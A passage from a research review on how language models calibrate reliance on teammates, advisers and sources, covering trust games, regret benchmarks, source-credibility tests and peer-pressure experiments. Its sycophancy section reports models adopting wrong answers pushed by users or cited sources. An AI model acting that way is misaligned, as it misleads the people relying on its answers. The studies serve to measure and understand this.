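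Only GPT-5.1 clearly fits its label once each model's checks are compared with those it made when D had always been right. Opus gave D only 12 per cent of its checks in that case, so one failure doubled D's share. About 45 per cent of the extra checks Opus made after the failure went to D, compared with about 66 per cent for GPT-5.1 and about 36 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro supposedly singles out the culprit, but its checks of teammates who had done nothing wrong also rose by about 1.4 per game, compared with 0.4 for Opus.

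Rechecking everyone can be reasonable. If a volunteer dies and nobody has solved D's puzzle independently, any of the other agents' answers could have been the wrong one. Once a check shows that D's answer was wrong, there is less reason to recheck the others.

### What hesitation costs

GPT-5.1 had the highest average score under every pattern of failures, from 3.80 coins per agent with a reliable D to 2.60 when D failed in the first three games. Gemini 2.5 Flash always had the lowest, between 0.69 and 1.17. The order of the models in between varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Sonnet with a reliable D (3.79 against 3.08) but lower when D failed in the first two games (1.92 against 2.71).

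Flash's main problem was that its teams volunteered a password only 0.86 times per game, about half as often as GPT-5.1's. Across the runs with failures, Flash's agents survived 44 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1's, and 99 per cent of the deaths among Flash's agents came from random elimination after nobody had volunteered. Even GPT-5.1's agents died this way about twice as often as from a wrong password.

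Flash lost more coins to deaths than to checks. Its 5.61 checks per game cost each agent about 1.9 coins, which left a survivor with 2.1, and because only 44 per cent of agents survived, the average was 0.9. Flash would have averaged about 1.8 coins with the same checks and GPT-5.1's survival rate, and about 1.5 with GPT-5.1's checks and its own survival rate.

Chen calls this a failure to form trust, but hesitation may cause the checking rather than result from it. Every round without a volunteer gives the surviving agents another chance to check, so a model that is reluctant to volunteer will make more checks even if it has no doubts about its teammates. Even without any memory, Flash checked more than any other model, which suggests general caution rather than a judgement about D. Chu and Huang found that most of the models they tested also paid for needless checks, so the behaviour isn't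 limited to Flash or to this game.

GPT-5.1's success doesn't show that models should generally check less, because D fails on a fixed schedule whether or not anyone is watching. Perret and colleagues include a player that behaves well until it has earned its partner's trust and then cheats. A model that stops checking could lose much more with a teammate like that.

### Two failures in a row

The extra suspicion that Chen found after two failures in a row is visible in the share of checks that went to D. Sonnet gave D 57 per cent of its checks when D failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24 per cent when D failed in games 1 and 5, about the same as after a single failure. Opus gave D 53 and 37 per cent respectively.

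Chen points out that a preference for recent evidence can't explain this departure from simple counting, because it would make a model more suspicious after the failures in games 1 and 5. Chen proposes that models keep a compressed story about their teammates, in which a pair of consecutive failures is summarized as "D is unreliable" but two scattered failures never form a clear pattern.

The averages exaggerate the effect in Opus. D gave the right answer in nine games of each run. All nine came after both failures when D failed in games 1 and 2, but three came after only one failure when D failed in games 1 and 5. If Opus treated D in those three games as it did in the single-failure condition, it must have given D about 43 per cent of its checks in the remaining six. On that estimate, the gap is 10 points rather than 16. The same adjustment barely changes Sonnet's gap. Chen's game-by-game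 charts also show the suspicion lasting into later games, most clearly for these two models.

When D failed in games 4 and 5, Opus gave D only 27 per cent of its checks, less than when the failures were spread out. That figure includes three games played before D had failed at all, but correcting for this in the same way raises it only to 35 per cent. So two failures in a row did not make Opus especially suspicious unless they came at the very start. Sonnet did respond to the later pair, giving D 39 per cent of its checks, or about 46 per cent after the correction.

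From the sixth game on, the three patterns differ only in the order of successes and failures. The earlier objection was that order matters to a learner that expects good and bad spells. To test this, suppose such a learner believes that D is right 95 per cent of the time in a good spell and 50 per cent in a bad one, that the two are equally likely at the start, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of a switch after each game. The table compares this learner's estimate of D before game 9 with the counting formula's estimate and the fading estimate (learning rate 0.3).

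| Chance that D is right in game 9 | Failures in games 1 and 2 | Failures in games 1 and 5 | Failures in games 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting formula | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Estimate that fades | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Good and bad spells | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The learner that believes in bad spells trusts D less after failures in games 4 and 5 than after failures in games 1 and 5. The last failure is equally recent in both cases, but two failures in a row are a stronger sign of a bad spell. Sonnet showed the same pattern, so its reaction to the later pair is not unreasonable, even though it differs from simply counting failures.

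This explanation doesn't account for the early pair. By game 9, D has had six good games, and the same learner is less suspicious of D than after either of the other patterns. Yet Sonnet and Opus were more suspicious of D after the early pair than after the spread failures. None of the three learners predicts that, so the objection doesn't refute Chen's claim here.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, giving D a larger share of their checks after the later failures. In games 9 to 11, GPT-5.1 gave D 92 per cent of its checks if D had failed in games 4 and 5, compared with 82 per cent if D had failed in games 1 and 2. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 43 and 21 per cent. Chen suggests that a failure causes more lasting suspicion when it breaks a record of good work. But the failures in games 4 and 5 were also more recent, and both the fading estimate and the learner that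 believes in spells predict more suspicion for that reason alone. Research on people doesn't favour either explanation, because earlier studies of automation have had conflicting results on whether early or late failures damage trust more, according to *How Can I Trust You?*

Language models seem able to learn in both of these ways. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) showed small open models 100 rolls of a loaded die that began to favour a different face halfway through. The models' predictions were closest to those of a Bayesian learner that gradually forgets old evidence. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) used sequences produced by a hidden state that changes over time, much as a partner may go through good and bad spells. Models predicted these sequences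 with close to the best possible accuracy. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that how they do this is unknown. Predicting a sequence of symbols is also easier than deciding whether to spend a coin to check a teammate's work.

### How to explain the suspicion after an early pair

There are at least two ways to explain the Claude models' reaction to the early pair. One is that the agents didn't have the same evidence under both patterns. After a single failure in game 1, a team may know only that some answer was wrong. If the team fails the next game too, the agents have a strong reason to solve D's puzzle and find out who was wrong. If the next three games go well, they may never conclude that it was D. D failed twice under both patterns, but the agents may have blamed it twice under the early pair and once or not at all under the other pattern. A model that only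 counted the failures it had attributed to D could then produce the effect.

Chen's alternative explanation is that the summary reduces a sequence of results to a verdict. If the model writes that D is unreliable but leaves out how often D has been right, it has no tally to update in later games. The clustering effect would then come from how models write notes, and might disappear if they could see the original results.

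An experiment could separate these explanations by announcing after every game whether D was right, so that agents always have the same evidence. Agents would get the usual summary in half of the runs and a complete list of D's results in the other half. If the announcements alone remove the extra suspicion after an early pair, the agents had previously failed to notice some of D's errors. If the suspicion remains with the summary but not with the list, the summary is causing it.

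The experimenter could also edit the summaries directly. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the visible history in repeated games between models with an invented record of cooperation, keeping the prompt the same length, and much of the lost cooperation returned. In Chen's game, an experimenter could change only the remarks about D in a summary and leave those about the team's routine in place. This would also show how much of the fall from the memoryless baseline is due to D's record.

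Telling agents whether D's reliability can change would test whether the order of the failures matters because they believe D has good and bad spells. If the order still matters to agents who know that D's reliability is fixed, the model may be unable to maintain a steady estimate. Researchers are also unsure which of these explanations applies to people. In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* (Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues, 2024), participants predicted which of two rods lightning would strike. Their predictions followed the most recent strike even though the odds stayed constant for hundreds of strikes at a time. The usual explanation is that people wrongly assume the odds are changing, but Prat-Carrabin and colleagues argue that precise beliefs are demanding for the brain to maintain.

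The runs would need to be much longer than 11 games. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014) had each of 16 players make 192 decisions with the help of an adviser whose incentives changed during the game. They fitted 12 models of learning to the choices. In the best-fitting model, players tracked both how good the advice was and how changeable the adviser's intentions were. Players also did a version in which a blindfolded adviser drew the advice from decks of cards, which removed the adviser's intentions but not the need to learn. A similar control in Chen's game would replace D with an unreliable calculator that has the same record. If models checked the calculator as much as they checked D, their suspicion would come from a general ability to learn what is reliable, not from anything specific to teammates.

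## Comparing reliance with the best possible decision

Chen's game showed that some models check a teammate less after the teammate does good work, but it did not show how many checks would have been right. An experimenter has to know the best decision to say whether a model trusts a partner too much or too little. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which they could calculate the expected cost of every available action.

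### Why results are a poor standard

Researchers who study how people use AI advice usually call reliance appropriate if a person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition leads to contradictions. When people with AI advice do better than they would alone but worse than the AI, they seem to follow its advice too rarely. Yet researchers using this definition find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as overreliance.

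The definition judges a decision by how it turned out. In the earlier checking example, a model should accept the work of a partner who is right 95 per cent of the time. One piece in twenty will be wrong, and the definition counts accepting that piece as a mistake, even though the model should make the same choice again.

Guo and colleagues instead compare a person's expected payoff with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following advice too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a model receives equal amounts of work from a partner who is wrong 5 per cent of the time and one who is wrong 30 per cent of the time. It loses an average of 0.75 points per piece if it checks only the less reliable partner's work, and 1.375 if it checks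 a random half of all the work. The number of checks is the same either way, so the whole difference is discrimination loss, and counting checks would not reveal it.

The best amount of reliance can also depend on the skill of whoever receives the advice. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how reliable a source must be for its answers to help a model, and found that this threshold rises with the model's own competence. Deciding whether to defer based on the source alone was not the best policy for any of the nine models. Chu and Huang avoid this complication because their prompts give the cost and result of each alternative to relying on the partner.

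### Working backwards from the last decision

Each scenario has three decisions. In one scenario, a partner can do a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a final job of type X. For each job, the model can delegate to the partner or use a backup. Delegating loses points only if the partner fails (4, 8 and 12 points for the three jobs), and it reveals whether the partner succeeded. A backup guarantees that the job gets done, but it uses up 1.8, 2.6 or 3.5 points, respectively, and reveals nothing about the partner.

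The prompt also describes the partner. For each type of job, the partner has a 70 per cent chance of being in a good state, in which it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it is in a bad state and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. After the first job, a software change has a 40 per cent chance of replacing the partner's state for X with a new one, which is equally likely to be good or bad.

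The calculation starts with the final job. If the partner succeeded at the first X job, the probability of a good state for X rises from 0.70 to 0.875, then falls to 0.725 because of the possible software change. The partner's chance of success is then 73.5 per cent, so delegating loses 3.18 points on average, which is better than losing 3.5 by buying a backup. If the partner failed the first job, delegating the final job would lose 5.88, so the model should buy the backup. It should also buy the backup if it bought one for the first job and so learned nothing, because delegating would then lose 3.94.

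Delegating the first job therefore has an expected cost of 1.12 for that job, 2.24 for the Y job and 3.27 for the last job, or 6.63 in total. If the model buys a backup first, the three figures are 1.80, 2.24 and 3.50, or 7.54 in total, so the model should delegate.

Chu and Huang apply the same method to every scenario:

*Q*ₜ(*h*, *a*) = E[*c*ₜ | *h*, *a*] + Σₒ P(*o* | *h*, *a*) × *V*ₜ₊₁(*h*, *a*, *o*)

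*V*ₜ(*h*) = the lowest *Q*ₜ(*h*, *a*) among the available actions

Here *h* is everything the model has read or observed so far, *a* is an action, *c*ₜ is the cost at decision *t*, and *o* is a possible piece of feedback. *Q* is the expected cost of an action if the model makes the best choices afterwards, and *V* is the expected cost of the best action. *V*₄ is zero because nothing happens after the third decision.

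The regret of an action is *Q*ₜ(*h*, *a*) − *V*ₜ(*h*), the expected cost the model could have avoided. Buying a backup for the first job has a regret of 0.91. Delegating that job has zero regret, even if the partner then fails.

### What information is worth

Of that 0.91, 0.68 is the price of the backup minus the expected loss from delegating. The other 0.23 is the expected value of information, which is how much the result of the first job would lower the expected cost of later decisions. The result of the Y job has no such value because it cannot change the best choice for the final X job.

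*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that the same is true of any check that cannot change the model's action. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of how models gather information from people, gives an example. In a candy-blending task, new prices for glucose syrup and maltose would each reduce the maximum profit. Only the maltose price changes the best blend, so asking about it can improve the decision, while a model loses nothing by not asking about the glucose syrup price.

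Useful information can also cost more than it saves. In another of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source before the work starts. The test lowers the expected cost of later decisions by only 0.046, so buying it has a regret of about 0.25. Six of the seven models bought it. Gemini 3.8 Flash saw the source pass and then made the best choices for the rest of the scenario, so an evaluator who looked only at its later decisions would have missed the mistake.

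### Results for seven models

Chu and Huang gave each model the 324 scenarios without any tools. To compare scenarios with different costs, they divided the regret of each decision by the regret of the worst available action, so 0 per cent is the best choice and 100 per cent is the worst.

| Model | All three decisions optimal | Average scaled regret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.22% |
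| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.19% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 2.96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 7.99% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.19% |

Sol's result shows that a language model can make nearly optimal decisions about partners when it knows the rules. The other models' average regret is low mainly because most of their decisions were correct and had none, but their mistakes could still have high regret. Gemini made 66 errors in 972 decisions, and its average mistake had roughly half the regret of the worst available action.

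The table makes DeepSeek and Qwen look worse at these decisions than they were. If the scoring software couldn't find an action in a reply, it counted an error and ended the scenario, which removed any later decisions. DeepSeek lost 82 decisions this way. Each unreadable reply can remove at most two, so at least 41 of DeepSeek's 77 errors were unreadable replies, as were at least 49 of Qwen's 158.

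A model can have a perfect run without adapting to its partner. Adapting brings no benefit in 47 of the scenarios, and each model played the other 277 only once. In the scenario with the X and Y jobs, a model that always delegates gets all three decisions right whenever the first job succeeds, which has a 72 per cent chance.

### Responding to evidence and responding correctly

The 36 pairs of histories are a better test of adaptation because the model has to make a decision after each version of the evidence. In five of the pairs, the best action is the same for both histories. One of these uses the X and Y jobs, and its histories differ only in whether the partner succeeded at Y, so the model should delegate the final X job either way.

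Chu and Huang scored each pair in two ways. One score records whether the model changed its action when it should have and kept it when it should have. The other requires both actions to be optimal.

| Model | Changed or kept its action as it should | Both actions optimal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 | 31 |
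| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 29 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 32 | 29 |

Gemini, DeepSeek and Sonnet had perfect scores for changing or keeping their actions, but made optimal choices in both histories in only 97.2, 94.4 and 86.1 per cent of pairs, respectively. So none of the three has a static policy, though each relied on a partner by the wrong amount at least once. A test that measured only changes in behaviour would have missed these errors.

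The evidence is less clear about how common the problem is. Across all the models, there were 20 cases in which a model correctly changed or kept its action but chose a wrong one. Six came from the contract scenario described earlier, which every model except Sol got wrong and which was Gemini's only failure. Because six models failed on the same pair, the wording of the task may be partly to blame, although Sol's correct answers show that the task can be solved.

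Negotiation experiments have found a similar gap. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), models negotiated repeatedly in groups that included a covert adversary. They identified the adversary within a few games, but without guidance on how to use this knowledge, they did not do significantly better than models that kept no record of trust.

### Mistakes made before any evidence arrived

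Chu and Huang also examined four kinds of mistake that models made in their first decision.

| Model | Bought a needless test (32 scenarios) | Skipped a worthwhile test (42) | Chose the immediate saving over learning (15) | Helped the wrong channel (74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
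| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 | 14 | 8 |

The tests come from 74 scenarios with two "channels", which may be two partners or two parts of the work. The model can pay to test either channel before the work starts, and one of them may later be replaced. Nearly all the needless tests were of the channel that would stay. This makes some sense, because the result would remain relevant, but the test wasn't worth the price. In 17 scenarios, neither test would have been worth having even if it were free. Sonnet bought a test in 15 of those scenarios, and Gemini did in 12.

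Sonnet skipped testing in 3 of the 32 scenarios where skipping was best and in 2 of the 42 where it was a mistake, so its decision to test hardly depended on whether a test was worthwhile. DeepSeek distinguished the two cases much better, skipping 22 of the 32 needless tests and 2 of the 42 worthwhile ones.

Some models made the opposite mistake, avoiding a small extra immediate cost that would have helped them learn about a partner. In 15 scenarios, the action with the lowest immediate cost was not the best one, because another action produced more useful feedback. In one route-planning scenario, the model could reserve the routes of two advisers at an expected immediate cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser at a cost of 1.860. Relying on one adviser lowers the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68 because the model learns whether that adviser was right, whereas reserving both routes shows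 only whether at least one worked. Haiku chose the action with the lowest immediate cost in all 15 scenarios and Sonnet in 14, while Sol never did.

Chu and Huang then compared seven of these scenarios with versions in which the model had to buy an audit to get early feedback. Sonnet made the best first choice in all seven audit versions but in none of the originals. Chu and Huang conclude that Sonnet readily buys explicit audits but overlooks what it could learn through ordinary work. Sonnet may have weighed the audit's benefits correctly, but it bought a test in nearly every other scenario that offered one, so a habit of buying tests explains the result just as well.

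Models also gave help where it did less good. In an assembly task, help costs 0.6 for either channel. It raises channel P's chance of success from 69 to about 85 per cent, and channel Q's from 55 to 78 per cent. Q improves more, but helping P is better because of how the later jobs depend on it. The expected total cost is 12.4 when P is helped and 14.3 when Q is helped. Sonnet helped Q, as would a model that always helps whichever channel improves most.

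In each of these mistakes, the model failed to predict what an action would reveal or improve. It had no record of its partner yet, so it could not have failed to learn from one. The history pairs are much more relevant to whether models learn about partners, and the models did better on them.

### Giving models the exact probabilities

Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios and told the model the exact probability of each possible state of its partner before every decision. The model didn't have to update those probabilities itself, but it still had to plan.

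The effect was small and mixed. Haiku corrected six decisions and Luna corrected four, but Haiku got five wrong that it had got right before, and Luna three. Across all seven models, 18 decisions improved and 10 got worse, out of 396 in which the model saw the same history and gave a readable answer both times. Chu and Huang say that the probabilities introduced new failure modes. But they ran each version only once, so some of these changes could be random variation. Running the original prompt twice would show how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same.

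Qwen seems to be an exception mainly because the extra text giving the probabilities helped it produce an answer the software could read. It got all three decisions right in 20 scenarios with the probabilities and only 12 without them. Of the eight decisions it corrected after the same history, six had been unreadable the first time.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, separate poor choices from poor information by dividing regret into the loss from acting against one's own beliefs and the loss from not knowing the true state. In a grid world where gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key and reach a goal, the loss from acting against its beliefs fell from 0.47 to 0.27 after the model wrote out its reasoning, while the loss from not knowing the state rose from 0.21 to 0.31. These numbers are uncertain because Okcu and colleagues had to infer the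 model's beliefs from its internal activity and its goals from its choices. An experimenter studying partners could ask the model for its estimate directly, as suggested earlier for the trust game.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The prompt gives the reliability of each kind of partner and the probability that the partner is of that kind. The model has to update these probabilities and plan ahead, but it never has to discover what kinds of partner exist or whether a partner's behaviour can change. Scores therefore don't show whether a model could work out an unfamiliar partner's reliability from experience. A model that could do this may still score low because it gets the arithmetic wrong.

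Chu and Huang also wrote all the tasks. The 324 scenarios are variations on 74 blueprints, which fell into only 31 groups when they sorted them by how the partner's results affect costs. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole blueprints, which accounts for the similarity between scenarios built from the same blueprint but not for the different tasks other people might have written. With a single run per scenario, they also couldn't measure how much a model's choices vary from run to run.

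The standard assumes that only expected cost matters. A person who buys more protection than it recommends may dislike risk. That would not justify a model doing the same in the X and Y scenario, because the prompt told the models to minimize the total expected cost. But a company might want an AI agent to be more cautious, particularly where a failure could do lasting damage, so buying extra protection could be the right choice when the agent is deployed.

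There is no comparison with people either, so the results can't show whether the models rely on partners better or worse than humans would. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication yet, though one would be fairly easy because Chu and Huang have released the prompts, the feedback and the scoring code.

### Partners of unknown reliability

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the discovery problem that Chu and Huang leave out. In each of 50 rounds, a model chose one of two peers to answer simple arithmetic questions, without being told how reliable either was. Each prompt listed how often the model had chosen each peer and how often that peer had been right, and included a reminder that a peer with few attempts might deserve another try.

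Choi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 with the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. UCB adds a bonus to each peer's success rate, with larger bonuses for peers it has tried less often, and chooses the peer with the higher total. In 30 runs with one peer who was right 60 per cent of the time and another who was right 50 per cent of the time, the models tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs they settled on the worse one.

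Settling early on one peer can have little effect on the number of correct answers. A model that always chose the worse of those two peers would lose only five correct answers in 50 rounds on average. The models also stuck to one peer when both were right half the time, where the choice made no difference to the expected score. Qwen's behaviour is stronger evidence of a problem, because it often gave nearly all the questions to a peer who was right 10 per cent of the time when the other was right 50 per cent of the time. That loses up to 20 correct answers.

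UCB is also not the best possible policy, so doing worse than UCB is not the same as regret in Chu and Huang's sense. An experimenter could get an exact standard by drawing each peer's reliability at random from a range stated in the prompt. Chu and Huang's method would then give the best choice in every round, while the model would still have to learn each peer's reliability from experience.

In another experiment, one peer was right 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. In half its runs, Qwen chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. This fell to 23 per cent of runs when Choi and colleagues put the UCB formula in the prompt, and to none when they supplied the calculated scores. Exact probabilities helped much less in Chu and Huang's experiment, probably because a probability describes only the partner. A UCB score also includes the value of learning more, so the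 model only has to pick the higher number.

### Other exact standards

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* calculated how much a single piece of advice should change a model's answer. It gave models multiple-choice questions, each with an answer suggested by a source of stated accuracy. If a source that is right with probability *r* suggests one of four answers, and its errors are spread evenly over the other three, the log-odds of the suggested answer should change by log(3*r* / (1 − *r*)). Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent should therefore increase the shift by 5.89. It increased by only 1.46 in Qwen 3.5-2B and 0.40 in Gemma 4-E2B, so both models distinguished far too little between accurate and inaccurate sources.

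*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found the opposite error. Advice that contradicted a model's first answer changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while advice that agreed with the answer changed it by nearly the right amount. The two results are compatible because a model can give too much weight to advice in general and still adjust too little for who gave it.

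Two other benchmarks have exact standards but don't test learning about a partner. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) includes a game in which a model looks for a prize hidden in one of several boxes. Each check reduces the prize's value. If a check leaves 80 per cent of the value, the model should choose a box without checking once it is more than 80 per cent sure that the box holds the prize. *TandemBench* (2026) calculates the regret of plans for several agents, but the model sees all the relevant information and doesn't have to adapt to independent partners.

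## Reactions to labels, motives and majorities

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* gave models a source's accuracy as a number in the prompt. Many other experiments describe the source in words, by its job, its financial interests or how many peers agree with it, and measure how far the model follows it. Researchers often cite the results as evidence about trust. They have some reason to, because adopting an answer that may be wrong is a form of reliance, and models tend to favour the same kinds of source as people do.

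But such an experiment can't show by itself that a model learns from interaction. The experimenter supplies the cue as part of the task, and the model usually makes one decision with no earlier experience of the source. A model that had learned from its training text that experts are usually right would follow an expert, even if its policy were static and it could never learn that this particular expert was often wrong.

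### What models expect from a stranger

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* measures how trustworthy 20 models predict an unknown partner will be. The experimenters showed each model five exchanges from a trust game and asked what share of the money the next receiver would return. They used its answer to generate five new exchanges at random, showed it only those, and asked again. After 30 repetitions, the answers no longer depended on the first five exchanges, and the experimenters took the distribution of answers as the model's prior.

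In experiments where the money a person sends is tripled, human receivers return 37 per cent of the tripled amount on average. GPT-4.1's prior came closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. Senders profit only when more than a third comes back, so even a small difference in the predicted return can determine whether a model should send a stranger anything.

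The method assumes that the model learns from the exchanges it sees. A model that always answered 37 per cent, whatever the exchanges contained, would also appear to have a human-like average expectation. The theory also assumes that the model draws its answer at random from a range of plausible values. Suppose a model had exactly the human prior, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, but always gave its average estimate. Its answers would have a standard deviation of only about 8 points, so its prior would look narrower than it was.

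GPT-4.1's expectations also varied with the persona the experimenters gave a player, and stereotypes about how warm and competent such people are predicted the variation well. In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) ran 43,200 simulated experiments with five models in five scenarios, such as deciding on a loan request, and varied the described person's competence, benevolence and integrity. In most cases these qualities strongly predicted how much the model trusted the person. Age, religion and gender also affected trust in some cases, especially when money was involved.

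A lender has good reason to care about an applicant's integrity and much less reason to care about their religion. A model could have learned from human writing to associate both with trustworthiness, and a single decision doesn't show whether a good repayment record would override either association.

### Institutions, popularity and hearsay

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how the type of source affects which of two conflicting facts a model accepts. They gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables about invented people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and neither version was more plausible. The models chose between the two details, first without sources and then with a source for each table. If a model gives one answer a probability of 50 per cent without sources and 70 per cent with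 them, its preference for that answer's source is 20 percentage points.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. All of them tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. Because the sources and facts were invented, the models can't have been recalling a particular newspaper's reliability, so these preferences must come from general expectations about types of source.

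Models often reversed these preferences when the less credible source's claim appeared several times. As in the earlier valve example, repeating a claim adds no new observation, so a calibrated reader would ignore the repetition. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent and kept at least 72.5 per cent of the original preferences.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) summarizes a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues. The models distinguished reliable from unreliable sources little better than chance and gave popularity about twice as much weight as reliability.

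Jhang's experiment changed only the words that introduced a piece of information, using either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Models then estimated the probability of a related claim. In 13 of 15 set-ups, their estimates moved 2 to 9 percentage points less in the expected direction after "Someone said that". Discounting an anonymous report is sensible, but the test data specify only which direction each estimate should move, so we can't tell from them whether the discount was the right size.

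### The speaker's motives

A source may know the truth and have a reason to hide it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a theory of how a listener should allow for this. The theory assumes that a speaker weighs the listener's interests against their own:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

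Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. Suppose a product would leave the listener $100 worse off. A speaker who earns a $10 commission will recommend it only if λ is below about 0.09, so a recommendation from a speaker with a higher λ is good evidence that the product isn't that bad. With a $1,000 commission, any speaker with λ below about 0.91 would recommend it, so the recommendation is much weaker evidence.

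In one experiment, models received recommendations about finance, property and medicine from speakers who ranged from strangers to loved ones and whose payment for the recommendation varied. Each model rated how good the recommended option was and, in separate conversations, how benevolent the speakers were and how much they gained from the payments. Wu and colleagues used the theory to predict the first rating from the other two. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

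These figures measure whether a model is consistent with its own view of the speakers, so a model that considered every salesman completely honest could score just as well. The reasoning models of the time did worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the advice itself but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it.

Consistency nearly disappeared when Wu and colleagues gave three models transcripts of 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. All the correlations were below 0.2. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised most of them significantly, but none exceeded about 0.31. With this added instruction, the theory fitted the shortest quarter of the transcripts better than the longest quarter in ten of twelve comparisons, which suggests that other details distracted the models from the speaker's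 motives.

The choice of material may explain part of the fall. The first experiment included speakers with nothing to gain, whereas every YouTuber had a sponsor. Correlations tend to be lower when the cause hardly varies, even if people or models respond to it in the same way. The models also rated all 16 speakers in a scenario in one conversation, so they could compare them, but rated each advert separately. A fairer comparison would mix sponsored and unsponsored reviews of the same products.

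### A stated accuracy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's beliefs, even false ones. Researchers usually explain it as a desire for approval learned in training. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy about facts is mostly a model giving too much weight to a claim in its input, whoever makes it.

One study used multiple-choice questions that four models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) could answer correctly on their own. Each prompt added a claim in favour of a tempting wrong answer. The models adopted that answer more often when an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool endorsed it than when the user did. When the user and one of these sources supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. The results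 changed little when only a private grader, rather than the user, would see the answer, which is hard to explain if the models were seeking approval.

In another version, the prompt stated what percentage of earlier questions the source had answered correctly. The models adopted its wrong answer more often as the percentage rose, so they must have used the number. Well-calibrated models would show this rise, but so would many badly calibrated ones. The right response to the percentage depends on how sure a model is of its own answer. Suppose a question has ten options and the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. A model that assigns a probability of 90 per cent to its own answer and 5 per cent to the source's should switch if the source is right more than 67 per cent of the time. If those probabilities are 99 and 0.5 per cent, it should switch only if the source is right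 more than about 96 per cent of the time.

Shapira and colleagues also found that models that resist suggestions from users resist them from sources described as trustworthy too. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78 per cent of the time. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent. In this comparison, the model had first got half the questions wrong, and the suggestion was correct only for those. A model that accepted every suggestion would therefore get half the questions right, as would one that accepted none. Opus 5's low rates could be read as good judgement if the test is of sycophancy, or as stubbornness if it is of learning. Judging the model would require separate adoption rates for correct and incorrect suggestions.

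### Agreement among peers

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, came closer to testing the effect of an interaction history. In their benchmark, KAIROS, a model takes part in a quiz with several peers. It answers each question alone, then sees it again with the peers' answers and a scripted record of earlier rounds. The benchmark's "trust level", which ranges from 0 to 100 per cent, is the percentage of those rounds in which the peers agreed with the model, whether or not they were correct. The model is never given this number.

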